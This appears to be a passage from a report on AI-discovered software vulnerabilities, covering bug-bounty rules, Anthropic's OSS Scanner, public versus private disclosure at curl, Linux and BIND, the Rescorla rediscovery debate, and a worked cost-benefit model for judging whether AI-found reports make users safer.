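The strict rules become worthwhile at a triage burden of about 0.21. If a breach does a third as much damage, the threshold falls to 0.12, so it is higher for vendors with more to lose from an attack.

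The result assumes that the vendor leaves its bounty unchanged. A vendor that keeps adjusting its bounty never gains from the stricter rules in the main example, because it can already reduce the number of researchers by paying less. The paper also explains why a platform might miss the harm. With fewer rivals, each remaining expert wins more often, so the platform's per-researcher figures improve while the software becomes less safe.

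The exact threshold means little for a real project because the researchers chose the numbers for illustration. A more serious limitation is that the model contains no slop. All its reports come from searches by skilled people and take the same effort to process, so the model leaves out the main benefit of anti-spam rules. The model therefore shows a drawback of the rules but not whether they do more harm than good.

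It is still useful for comparing rules. A requirement that every reporter must meet, such as a full working exploit, takes up experts' time, while a spammer can use a model to fabricate one. A penalty for careless reports, such as a lost deposit, falls mostly on spammers. Oyama and colleagues conclude that a filter aimed at worthless reports is better than a general barrier, as long as it rarely rejects genuine ones.

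They also offer a test that projects could apply to their own records. A rule has helped if its savings exceed the number of valid severe reports lost times the damage from one exploited flaw. Suppose a rule saves $20,000 in triage and bounties, and valid severe reports fall from six to four. The rule has helped if an exploited flaw does less than $10,000 of damage. Above that, the test is inconclusive, because attackers may never find the two unreported flaws.

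In a volunteer project, unlike at the vendor in the model, maintainers do the triage while users suffer most of the damage. Exhausted maintainers may therefore reasonably choose stricter rules for reports than their users would want.

### Scans that maintainers ask for

Anthropic launched OSS Scanner on October 8, 2026, for projects that want its findings without waiting for a person to check them. To enroll, a core maintainer submits the project's address, a contact and a file that builds the software. Anthropic scans the code periodically and emails a bundle of reports, each with a reproducer and, where possible, a suggested patch. Only AI agents check the findings. Maintainers can tell the scanner which inputs to treat as hostile and how to rate severity, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*.

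*OSS Scanner* (Cornelißen, 2026) sets out the less prominent terms. Maintainers are responsible for checking every report and patch, and must keep each report secret until they have fixed the flaw. Anthropic accepts no liability for the consequences of a report, and caps its total liability at $1,000. A publication deadline applies only if Anthropic later confirms a finding by hand. A project can pause the reports or leave at any time. Nine projects had enrolled two days after the launch, including Homebrew and Bitcoin Core.

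The early reports were mostly accurate. Penetration testers who normally check Anthropic's findings examined 97 high- and critical-severity findings from an early version. They judged 85 fit for a normal disclosure, 11 genuine but duplicates, and one wrong. At wolfSSL, an encryption library, 72 of 74 reports were valid and five became CVEs. At curl, too, most findings were real defects but few were vulnerabilities. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation said that a report with a real exploit attached is "basically job done," because an engineer can verify it immediately.

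Cornelißen, who runs a scanning service himself, objects that the scanner moves the bottleneck from Anthropic's reviewers to the maintainers. He also thinks it favors the projects that need help least. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* does say that the service is for projects already able to keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Projects that can't keep up, such as a library maintained by two people in their spare time, have to wait for Anthropic's human reviewers.

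The restriction also protects such a library from a bundle of reports it couldn't handle. If large projects check their own findings, Anthropic's reviewers should have more time for small projects. Cornelißen's complaint about deadlines is harder to answer. He accepts that a deadline on unchecked findings would be unfair, but without one, a real flaw can sit in a mailbox indefinitely with nobody asking about it.

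Maintainers could also use AI to check the reports. In February 2026, HackerOne released AI tools for people who run bounty programs, according to Axios. Google, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud division, Microsoft and OpenAI have put up $12.5 million, part of it for AI tools to help maintainers with triage.

In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Bachmeyer (2026) doubts that filtering reports this way is safe. A model can wrongly reject genuine reports, as GPT-5 did with some from HackerOne, and it may also be bad at recognizing the kind of mistake it makes itself. Having software rerun each reproducer avoids part of the problem, because the result depends on the program's behavior and not on a model's assessment of the text. A person would still have to decide whether the behavior is a security problem.

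### Handling flaws in public

Keeping a report secret also takes work, because maintainers have to restrict who sees it, discuss it in a separate place and write the fix without the usual reviewers. On May 6, 2026, Linus Torvalds proposed the Linux kernel's rule that people must treat AI-found bugs as public. Tarreau replied that it would help the security list a lot, though he qualified his agreement. Later that month, Torvalds called private handling of these reports "a waste of time for everybody involved," as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux*.

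The argument for making reports public is that anyone with the same tool can find the same flaw. Bachmeyer points out that if the next finder is honest, the project gets a duplicate report, and if the next finder is an attacker, the attack begins while maintainers are still keeping the flaw secret. The secrecy may also have delayed the fix. In the same discussion, a software vendor, ROI AI, objected that publicity helps attackers and puts maintainers under more time pressure. Bachmeyer suspected that he was arguing with a bot advertising a product, but the objection is still a good one, because a public report tells attackers about a flaw they might not have found themselves.

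Which side is right depends on how often attackers rediscover flaws and how much faster maintainers work in public. Oyama and colleagues cite figures from the research organization RAND, collected before AI tools were common, showing that fewer than 1 percent of flaws were found by someone else within 90 days. At that rate, secrecy gives good protection. Same-day duplicate reports to the kernel project suggest a far higher rate for AI-found bugs, at least in well-known software. The project limits the risk of working in public somewhat by keeping reproducers private.

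DNS developers had a similar surge in reports but plan instead to publish tests that reproduce a flaw along with its disclosure, because language models can now find most such flaws anyway, according to a June presentation by the Japanese domain registry JPRS (2026). By May 20, BIND's maintainers had triaged 130 outside reports in 2026, with 20 still waiting and another 500 internal findings to assess. Fewer than 10 percent of the reports were valid CVE reports. PowerDNS put its share at about 5 percent, according to the same presentation.

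In *Prepare for more frequent BIND security updates* (2026), ISC says it still develops fixes in a private repository and merges them just before a release. To save effort, ISC may leave some medium-severity flaws unfixed in older versions, and it promises CVEs only for flaws that score above 7.0 out of 10.

curl divides its reports by severity. Since October 26, people have had to report low- and medium-severity flaws as public issues, while high and critical ones stay private. More than 90 percent of recent submissions fell below high. Stenberg considered ignoring the low-severity flaws, but somebody else in the CVE program could then assign identifiers to them. He isn't worried that reporters will post a serious flaw publicly by mistake, since they almost never understate severity.

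curl now adds the fix for a minor flaw to its public code as soon as the fix works, but publishes the CVE record only with the next release. Because curl usually releases every eight weeks, attackers could have most of two months to study a flaw before users get a fixed version. Stenberg accepts this drawback for users and sees no way to avoid it. The policy is also in tension with OSS Scanner's terms, which require maintainers to keep reports secret until they have fixed the flaw.

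In return, Stenberg hopes for more help before each release. Researchers already use their models to check every newly published fix for mistakes or similar flaws nearby, and when a fix is handled in public, they can do this before it ships. He admits that each report takes as much work as before. The policy relieves curl's maintainers only if other people do some of that work.

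## Counting fixes and costs in a net assessment

Handling vulnerability reports is worth the effort only if it makes users safer. Long before AI could find flaws, researchers disagreed about whether it does. A net assessment of AI-found flaws has to weigh the attacks that fixes prevent against the effort and harm the fixes involve, including any attacks they make easier.

### The dispute over finding flaws

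Eric Rescorla argued in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004) that a researcher who finds a flaw and tells nobody may do less harm than one who reports it. Users install updates slowly, and a published fix reveals the flaw to attackers, who can then attack users who haven't updated. If the researcher keeps quiet, those attacks happen only if somebody else finds the flaw.

Let *r* be the chance that an attacker would find the flaw independently. Let *Q* be the damage that this attacker and a few associates would do in private, and *P* the damage that attackers in general do once the flaw is public. Reporting the flaw costs *P* for certain. Silence costs *Q* + *P*, but only if an attacker finds the flaw. Reporting therefore reduces the expected damage only if:

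*r* × (*Q* + *P*) > *P*

If private attacks do a quarter as much damage as public ones, for example, *r* has to exceed 80 percent.

Rescorla thought that *r* was small for two reasons. He assumed that people find flaws in no particular order, so two researchers searching a large program would seldom find the same one. He also found little sign that the supply of flaws was running out, since the rate of discovery showed no significant decline in four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0. Even when he pooled his data in a way that exaggerated any decline, half of the flaws would still be undiscovered after about two and a half years.

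He also expected *Q* to be small, because an attacker who uses a secret flaw widely will soon attack somebody who notices. He thought that even a flaw attackers were certain to find might be better left unreported for a while, since people prefer later damage to immediate damage. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, reporting the flaw now would be justified only if discovery by an attacker cost at least 12 percent more than discovery by a researcher.

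In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), Ozment challenged the first assumption. Microsoft had credited outside reporters with 182 of the flaws it announced between 2002 and 2004. Ozment confirmed that 14 of these, or 7.7 percent, were each found independently by two or three people while Microsoft was still working on a patch.

A year later, Ozment and Schechter disputed the claim about supply in *Milk or Wine*. Rescorla's database often had the wrong date for when a flaw entered the code, so they traced the history of each flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first. Reports of flaws in the oldest code fell from 58 in the first half of a seven-and-a-half-year period to 28 in the second. The decline was slow, since the median flaw in that code lasted at least 2.6 years. Ozment and Schechter couldn't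 measure how hard people were looking for flaws, so part of the decline could reflect less interest in finding them.

Two studies used larger samples. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) looked for repeated discoveries among more than 2,600 flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. The RAND report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) studied more than 200 exploits from a private source and checked how often outsiders had found the same flaws.

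| Study | Who found the same flaw | Period | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozment | Separate reporters to Microsoft | While a patch was pending | 7.7% |
| Herr and colleagues, all four programs | Separate reporters | While a patch was pending | 12.7% |
| Herr and colleagues, Chrome | Separate reporters | While a patch was pending | 10.8% |
| Herr and colleagues, Android | Separate reporters | While a patch was pending | 21.9% |
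| Ablon and Bogart | Exploit developers and the public | 90 days | 0.87% |
| Ablon and Bogart | Exploit developers and the public | One year | 5.76% |
| Ablon and Bogart | Exploit developers and the public | 14 years | 40% |

The first four rates probably miss many rediscoveries, because once a patch is public nobody has much reason to report the flaw again. The RAND rates are closer to what Rescorla meant by *r*, since they compare people who build attacks with people who publish flaws. Ablon and Bogart suggested that the overlap was small because the two groups looked for different flaws and used different techniques.

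None of these rates alone is high enough to reverse Rescorla's conclusion. At 12.7 percent, reporting reduces the damage only if private attacks do about seven times as much harm as public ones. Even at 40 percent, private attacks have to do one and a half times as much harm.

### What AI changes in the argument

AI most undermines the assumption that people find flaws in random order. Thor Lancelot Simon objected to this assumption in 2004, saying that in his experience different people tended to find the same bugs. Rescorla replied that how often this happens was an open question.

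*HoF-Bench* (2026) tested models below the frontier on 95 vulnerabilities that AI had already discovered. The best model found 65 in four passes, and three inexpensive models together found 70 for $66. Models also tend to miss the same flaws. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) gave eight AI agents code changes that introduced vulnerabilities. The three best agents together found about nine in ten, but all eight missed the same 23, far more than independent errors would produce.

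So *r* is probably high for flaws that current models can find and much lower for the rest. If *r* is two-thirds, about the share of flaws that the best model found in HoF-Bench, reporting reduces the damage as long as private attacks do at least half as much harm as public ones. Two-thirds is too high for software in general, because the test included only flaws that AI could find, and a real attacker might never scan an obscure program.

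This makes the argument about supply less important. If attackers and defenders use similar models, fixing what those models find protects users even if thousands of other flaws remain. But the protection may last only until the next model is released. In the code-review test, GPT-6 sol found 58 flaws that GPT-5.6 sol had missed, and missed only four that the older model had found.

The argument for waiting also becomes weaker. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, postponing damage by one month reduces its present value by about a quarter of one percent. If attackers will find a flaw within a month, reporting it now is justified as long as discovery by an attacker would be at least that much worse than the report.

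The size of *Q* is less clear. In reply to Rescorla, Birger Toedtmann objected that the paper left out automated, large-scale attacks. The RAND data also suggest that vulnerabilities can stay secret much longer than the month or so Rescorla considered typical. The exploits had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years, though one used sparingly may last longer than one used against thousands of machines.

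AI could also make reporting more dangerous. If attackers can turn a public fix into an exploit within hours, *P* rises. Rescorla noted that faster exploit development would raise *P* and that faster updating would lower it.

His argument was mainly about routinely publishing flaws of familiar types, and he allowed that research into automatic discovery might be worthwhile. Because AI scanning is automatic, though much of what it finds is familiar, his pessimistic conclusion doesn't carry over directly. An estimate still has to include the attacks that a fix can cause.

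### The terms of the estimate

For one reported finding, the expected benefit is:

Benefit = *S* × *U* × *A* × *H* × *C*

- *S* is the chance that maintainers release a fix.
- *U* is the share of users who install it before an attack would reach them.
- *A* is the chance that an attacker would otherwise have exploited the flaw.
- *H* is the harm such an attack would do if nobody had installed the fix.
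- *C* is the share of the protection that would not have come as soon without AI.

The last term, *C*, reduces the credit AI gets for fixes that would have happened anyway. Suppose an attack is equally likely at any time in the coming year, and a researcher without AI would have prompted the same fix in three months. AI has then prevented only attacks during those three months, so *C* is 25 percent.

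The costs are the maintainers' time for triage and repair, the other work this displaces, and the added risk of attack:

Net benefit = benefit − (triage and repair + displaced work + added attacks)

Displaced work is easy to count twice. If the value assigned to an hour of a maintainer's time already includes the work they would otherwise have done, the second term should cover only additional losses, such as the disruption from an urgent report. The third term covers attacks that happen because a report leaks, a fix reveals the flaw or a disclosure deadline passes before users can update.

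A full estimate would also subtract the finder's own costs. Running the models cost $66 in HoF-Bench, so the larger cost may be the skilled people needed to check the results.

### One hundred findings

Suppose a finder sends 100 AI-found reports to open-source projects. Maintainers confirm 5 as vulnerabilities in the low-acceptance case and 40 in the high-acceptance case. All the other inputs are the same in both cases, and all of them are invented:

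- Maintainers release fixes for 80 percent of confirmed vulnerabilities.
- Half of users install each fix in time.
- An attacker would otherwise have exploited 2 percent of the confirmed flaws, doing $500,000 of harm each time.
- Half of the protection would not have come as soon without AI.
- A confirmed vulnerability takes maintainers eight hours and any other report takes two. An hour costs $80, plus $20 for displaced work.
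- Each confirmed vulnerability carries a 0.1 percent chance of causing a $500,000 attack that would not have happened if nobody had reported the flaw.

Each released fix is then worth 0.5 × 0.02 × $500,000 × 0.5, or $2,500.

| | Low acceptance | High acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerabilities | 5 | 40 |
| Released fixes | 4 | 32 |
| Benefit of the fixes | $10,000 | $80,000 |
| Maintainers' hours | 230 | 440 |
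| Triage and repair | $18,400 | $35,200 |
| Displaced work | $4,600 | $8,800 |
| Added attacks | $2,500 | $20,000 |
| **Net benefit** | **−$15,500** | **+$16,000** |

With these inputs, the batch does more good than harm once maintainers confirm at least 23 of the 100 reports. But a higher acceptance rate can't guarantee a good result, because changing another input can reverse the sign. The next table changes one input at a time and gives the value at which the net benefit is zero:

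| Input | Value used | Break-even, low acceptance | Break-even, high acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of exploitation without the fix | 2% | 5.1% | 1.6% |
| Harm per attack | $500,000 | $1.5 million | $370,000 |
| Users who install in time | 50% | None | 40% |
| Credit due to AI | 50% | None | 40% |
| Added chance of attack per confirmed flaw | 0.1% | None | 0.18% |
| Full cost of a maintainer's hour | $100 | $33 | $136 |

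"None" means that no possible value would make the low-acceptance batch's benefit cover its costs. For example, even if every user installed every fix, the benefit would be $20,000 and the costs $25,500.

The chance of exploitation is the most troublesome input, because the evidence for it is weak and changing it can reverse the result in both cases. At 0.45 percent, the share of Anthropic's CVEs known to have been attacked, the high-acceptance batch would lose $46,000. At 10 percent, the low-acceptance batch would gain $24,500. The assessment needs the chance that a flaw would have been exploited if Anthropic hadn't found it. Neither figure estimates that, because the known attacks came after Anthropic found the flaws.

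The harm per attack can vary even more, because one library may run in billions of devices and another in a few hobby projects. A batch with few confirmed flaws in a widely used library could easily be worth more than one with many in obscure libraries.

However, greater harm per attack doesn't always favor reporting. In this example, reporting a confirmed flaw has a 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.5, or 0.4 percent, chance of preventing an attack. If reporting also added more than 0.4 percent to the chance of an equally harmful attack, the batch would do more harm than good even if it took none of the maintainers' time, and the harm would be greatest in the most important software. This is a form of Rescorla's objection, and the best protection against it is to get fixes to users quickly after they become visible.

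### Rediscovery and credit

If attackers are likely to find the same flaw, a fix is worth more. If other defenders are likely to find it, whoever reported it first deserves less credit. Both can happen at once, and a simple model shows how they interact. Suppose attackers find a given flaw at a rate of *a* per month and other defenders at a rate of *d*. Attackers exploit the flaw immediately, while defenders get it fixed immediately. If the original finder had stayed silent, the chance that an attacker would have found the flaw first within *t* months is:

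*a* / (*a* + *d*) × (1 − e^(−(*a* + *d*)*t*))

The part in parentheses is the chance that anybody finds the flaw in that time, and the fraction is the chance that the first person to do so is an attacker. The result takes the place of *A* × *C*:

| Attackers' monthly rate | Other defenders' monthly rate | Chance that an attacker is first within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 11% |
| 10% | 10% | 45% |
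| 1% | 10% | 7% |
| 10% | 1% | 67% |

If defenders and attackers both get ten times faster, the original report becomes about four times as valuable, even though another defender is just as likely as an attacker to find the flaw. Its value falls if only defenders get faster. A duplicate rate measured among researchers can't show whether attackers have sped up too.

For Chrome and Android, Herr and colleagues found that more than 60 percent of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. If another defender would have reported the flaw that soon, the first report prevented only a few weeks of exposure. The true share is probably somewhat lower, since later rediscoveries often came after the patch and went unrecorded.

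Credit also depends on what an assessment measures. In the code-review test, the other four agents found many flaws individually, but together they added only one to those the top four had found. An assessment of AI as a whole can credit all the flaws that people would otherwise have found later, while an assessment of one new model should credit only what it adds to existing models. If three AI companies each claim full credit for the same fix, adding their totals counts the prevented harm three times.

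AI may also have created some of the danger it removes. Suppose no person would have found an obscure flaw for ten years, but AI lets both attackers and defenders find it this month. Fixing the flaw greatly helps a defender who already faces attackers with AI. Compared with a world without AI, however, the fix only makes users as safe as they would have been anyway, and maintainers have spent hours on it. A net assessment should therefore list AI's help to attackers as a separate entry instead of counting every prevented AI attack as a gain from AI.

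### Duplicates, severity and silence

Duplicate reports take up maintainers' time without producing a second fix, but they help show how much protection a batch of fixes gives. If one team reports 50 flaws, and half of a second team's 40 findings are already on that list, fixing the first list would remove half the flaws that an attacker with the second team's tools would find.

That evidence is lost if a finder deletes duplicates from the record. *MobileCybench* (2026), a test of AI agents on mobile apps, counts 12 findings that maintainers validated, including any they already knew about, and doesn't claim to have found any of them first. The count is useful for showing that the findings were real, but not for assigning credit for the fixes.

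A count of fixes can be misleading because flaws differ in severity. In the high-acceptance example, the 32 fixed flaws might include 2 that could each cause $5 million of harm and 30 that could each cause $200,000. The average is still $500,000, but losing the two serious fixes would reduce the benefit by 63 percent and the number of fixes by only 6 percent.

Minor flaws may also be easier to rediscover. Herr and colleagues cite figures from Bugcrowd, where researchers rediscovered 16.9 percent of the most severe flaws but 28.1 and 25.8 percent of those in the next two tiers. A high duplicate rate in a batch of minor flaws therefore shouldn't raise the estimate for serious ones.

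Averages can also hide which flaws maintainers fix. Suppose one flaw could do $900,000 of harm and another $100,000, and maintainers fix only the first. Multiplying the average harm by the average chance of a fix gives $250,000 per flaw, or $500,000 for the pair, but the fix prevents $900,000 of harm. It is better to estimate the harm prevented at each severity level separately and add the results.

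A small number of known attacks doesn't prove that the flaws were harmless, because the exploits in the RAND study lasted so long that it's hard to rule out attacks nobody noticed. An attack that happened before anyone outside the project knew about the flaw suggests that the flaw was already dangerous, while one that began after the fix appeared may have resulted from disclosure. Comparing fixed flaws with similar ones that stayed unfixed for longer would give better evidence, but that needs detailed records from many projects.

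An attacker who loses one flaw may also use another. Ablon and Bogart point out that if vulnerabilities are plentiful, disclosing one gives users only modest protection. *H* should then be the additional harm that this flaw lets the attacker do. For the last easy way into a program, it may be close to the full harm of a break-in, but for one of fifty similar flaws, it could be close to zero until maintainers have fixed most of the others. This favors fixing a whole group of related flaws over fixing a few in each of many programs.

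Fixing ordinary bugs also has value, although the worked example counts it as zero. Suppose 45 of the 95 unconfirmed reports in the low-acceptance case describe real defects, and each takes two more hours to fix. The batch would break even if each of those fixes were worth about $545 to users. That seems plausible for a crash that many people run into, but much too high for a memory leak in a situation no user has encountered.

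### Who pays

The high-acceptance batch produces a net benefit of $16,000. Users gain $80,000 from the fixes and lose $20,000 to added attacks, while maintainers bear the remaining $44,000 in costs. If the maintainers are volunteers, they may have good reason to stop reading reports even though the overall result is positive.

Users, or the companies that depend on the software, could pay the maintainers the full $44,000 and still be better off. In the low-acceptance case, users gain only $7,500, which isn't enough to cover the maintainers' $23,000. A positive total shows that users could cover the maintainers' costs, not that anyone has, so an assessment should report those costs separately from the users' gains.

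### Which counts to report

Counts of released or installed fixes are better evidence about security than counts of findings, but they take longer to collect and depend less on the model that found the flaw.

| Indicator | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate findings | Shows how much a model flags | Includes false positives and repeats |
| Reviewer-validated findings | Shows how often the model is right about the code | Depends on which findings reviewers choose, and may ignore the project's threat model |
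| Accepted reports | Shows how often maintainers agree that there is a security problem | Depends on each project's standards and backlog |
| Released fixes | Shows how often users can protect themselves | Arrives late and counts minor and serious flaws equally |
| Installed fixes | Comes closest to measuring protection | Is hard to observe and depends on users' habits |

Released fixes are the best single indicator for most purposes, because outsiders can check them and each one requires both a real problem and a finished repair. Anthropic reports them on its dashboard but warns that a released patch may not be widely installed. Counting installed fixes would be better, but few open-source projects know who runs their software, so for most flaws assessors can only estimate installation from the uptake of similar updates.

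Released fixes alone can still mislead, as the examples above show. An assessment of a model's ability to find flaws in open-source software should report at least:

- the number of candidates, how many a person checked and how that person chose them
- the number of reports sent, divided by the projects' own verdicts into confirmed vulnerabilities, ordinary bugs, duplicates, false positives, "won't fix" and undecided
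- the severity that maintainers gave each confirmed vulnerability
- the number of released fixes, with a time-to-fix estimate that includes reports still open
- the number of findings that someone else had already reported or reported soon afterward
- the hours maintainers spent, measured in a sample of projects

Finders and projects already have records of most of these figures, except the hours. If a dozen projects logged their time for a month, the logs would provide a better basis for estimating them than anything now available. For a few serious flaws in publicly reachable servers, finders could also use scans to report the share of machines running a fixed version.

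Every figure also needs a date, because verdicts change. On November 9, 2026, VulnCheck counted 34 published OSS Scanner reports about curl. The curl maintainers had confirmed six as vulnerabilities, rejected 19 and not yet assessed the other nine. Nine days later, Stenberg counted five confirmed vulnerabilities among all 45 claims. Either the maintainers reversed one verdict or the two counts used different rules. In a batch this small, one changed verdict moves the confirmation rate by two or three percentage points.

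### Should capability have its own score?

Some people may object that maintainers' capacity shouldn't affect a model's score. If a company paid for two more maintainers on a project, the share of reports with a released fix might double, although the model had not improved. A better model could score worse if it found so many real flaws that maintainers fell further behind. An attacker who uses the model also doesn't have to wait for a maintainer, so a low share of fixes could make a dangerous model look weak.

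This is a good reason to publish a separate capability score, as MobileCybench does. It reports that AI agents found 19 of 24 known vulnerabilities in its test runs, and it keeps maintainers' verdicts on reported flaws separate. The test result is more useful than any count of patches for estimating how much a model could help attackers.

A capability score can't replace the net assessment. Money can pay for more maintainers, but a newcomer may need months to learn a complicated program, and in the meantime users are protected only by the fixes that reach them. The model also causes some of the apparent shortage of maintainers. A model that exaggerates severity, writes long reports or suggests bad patches takes more maintainer time per fix than one that doesn't, and a test that only measures whether the model found the flaw won't detect the difference.

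Reporting each stage separately lets readers estimate what extra money would achieve. Raising the share of confirmed vulnerabilities with a released fix from 80 to 90 percent would add $10,000 of benefit in the high-acceptance example, but $1,250 in the low-acceptance example. Paying for more repair work therefore does much more good when the reports are accurate. A project that receives mostly bad reports would gain more from better checking before the reports arrive.
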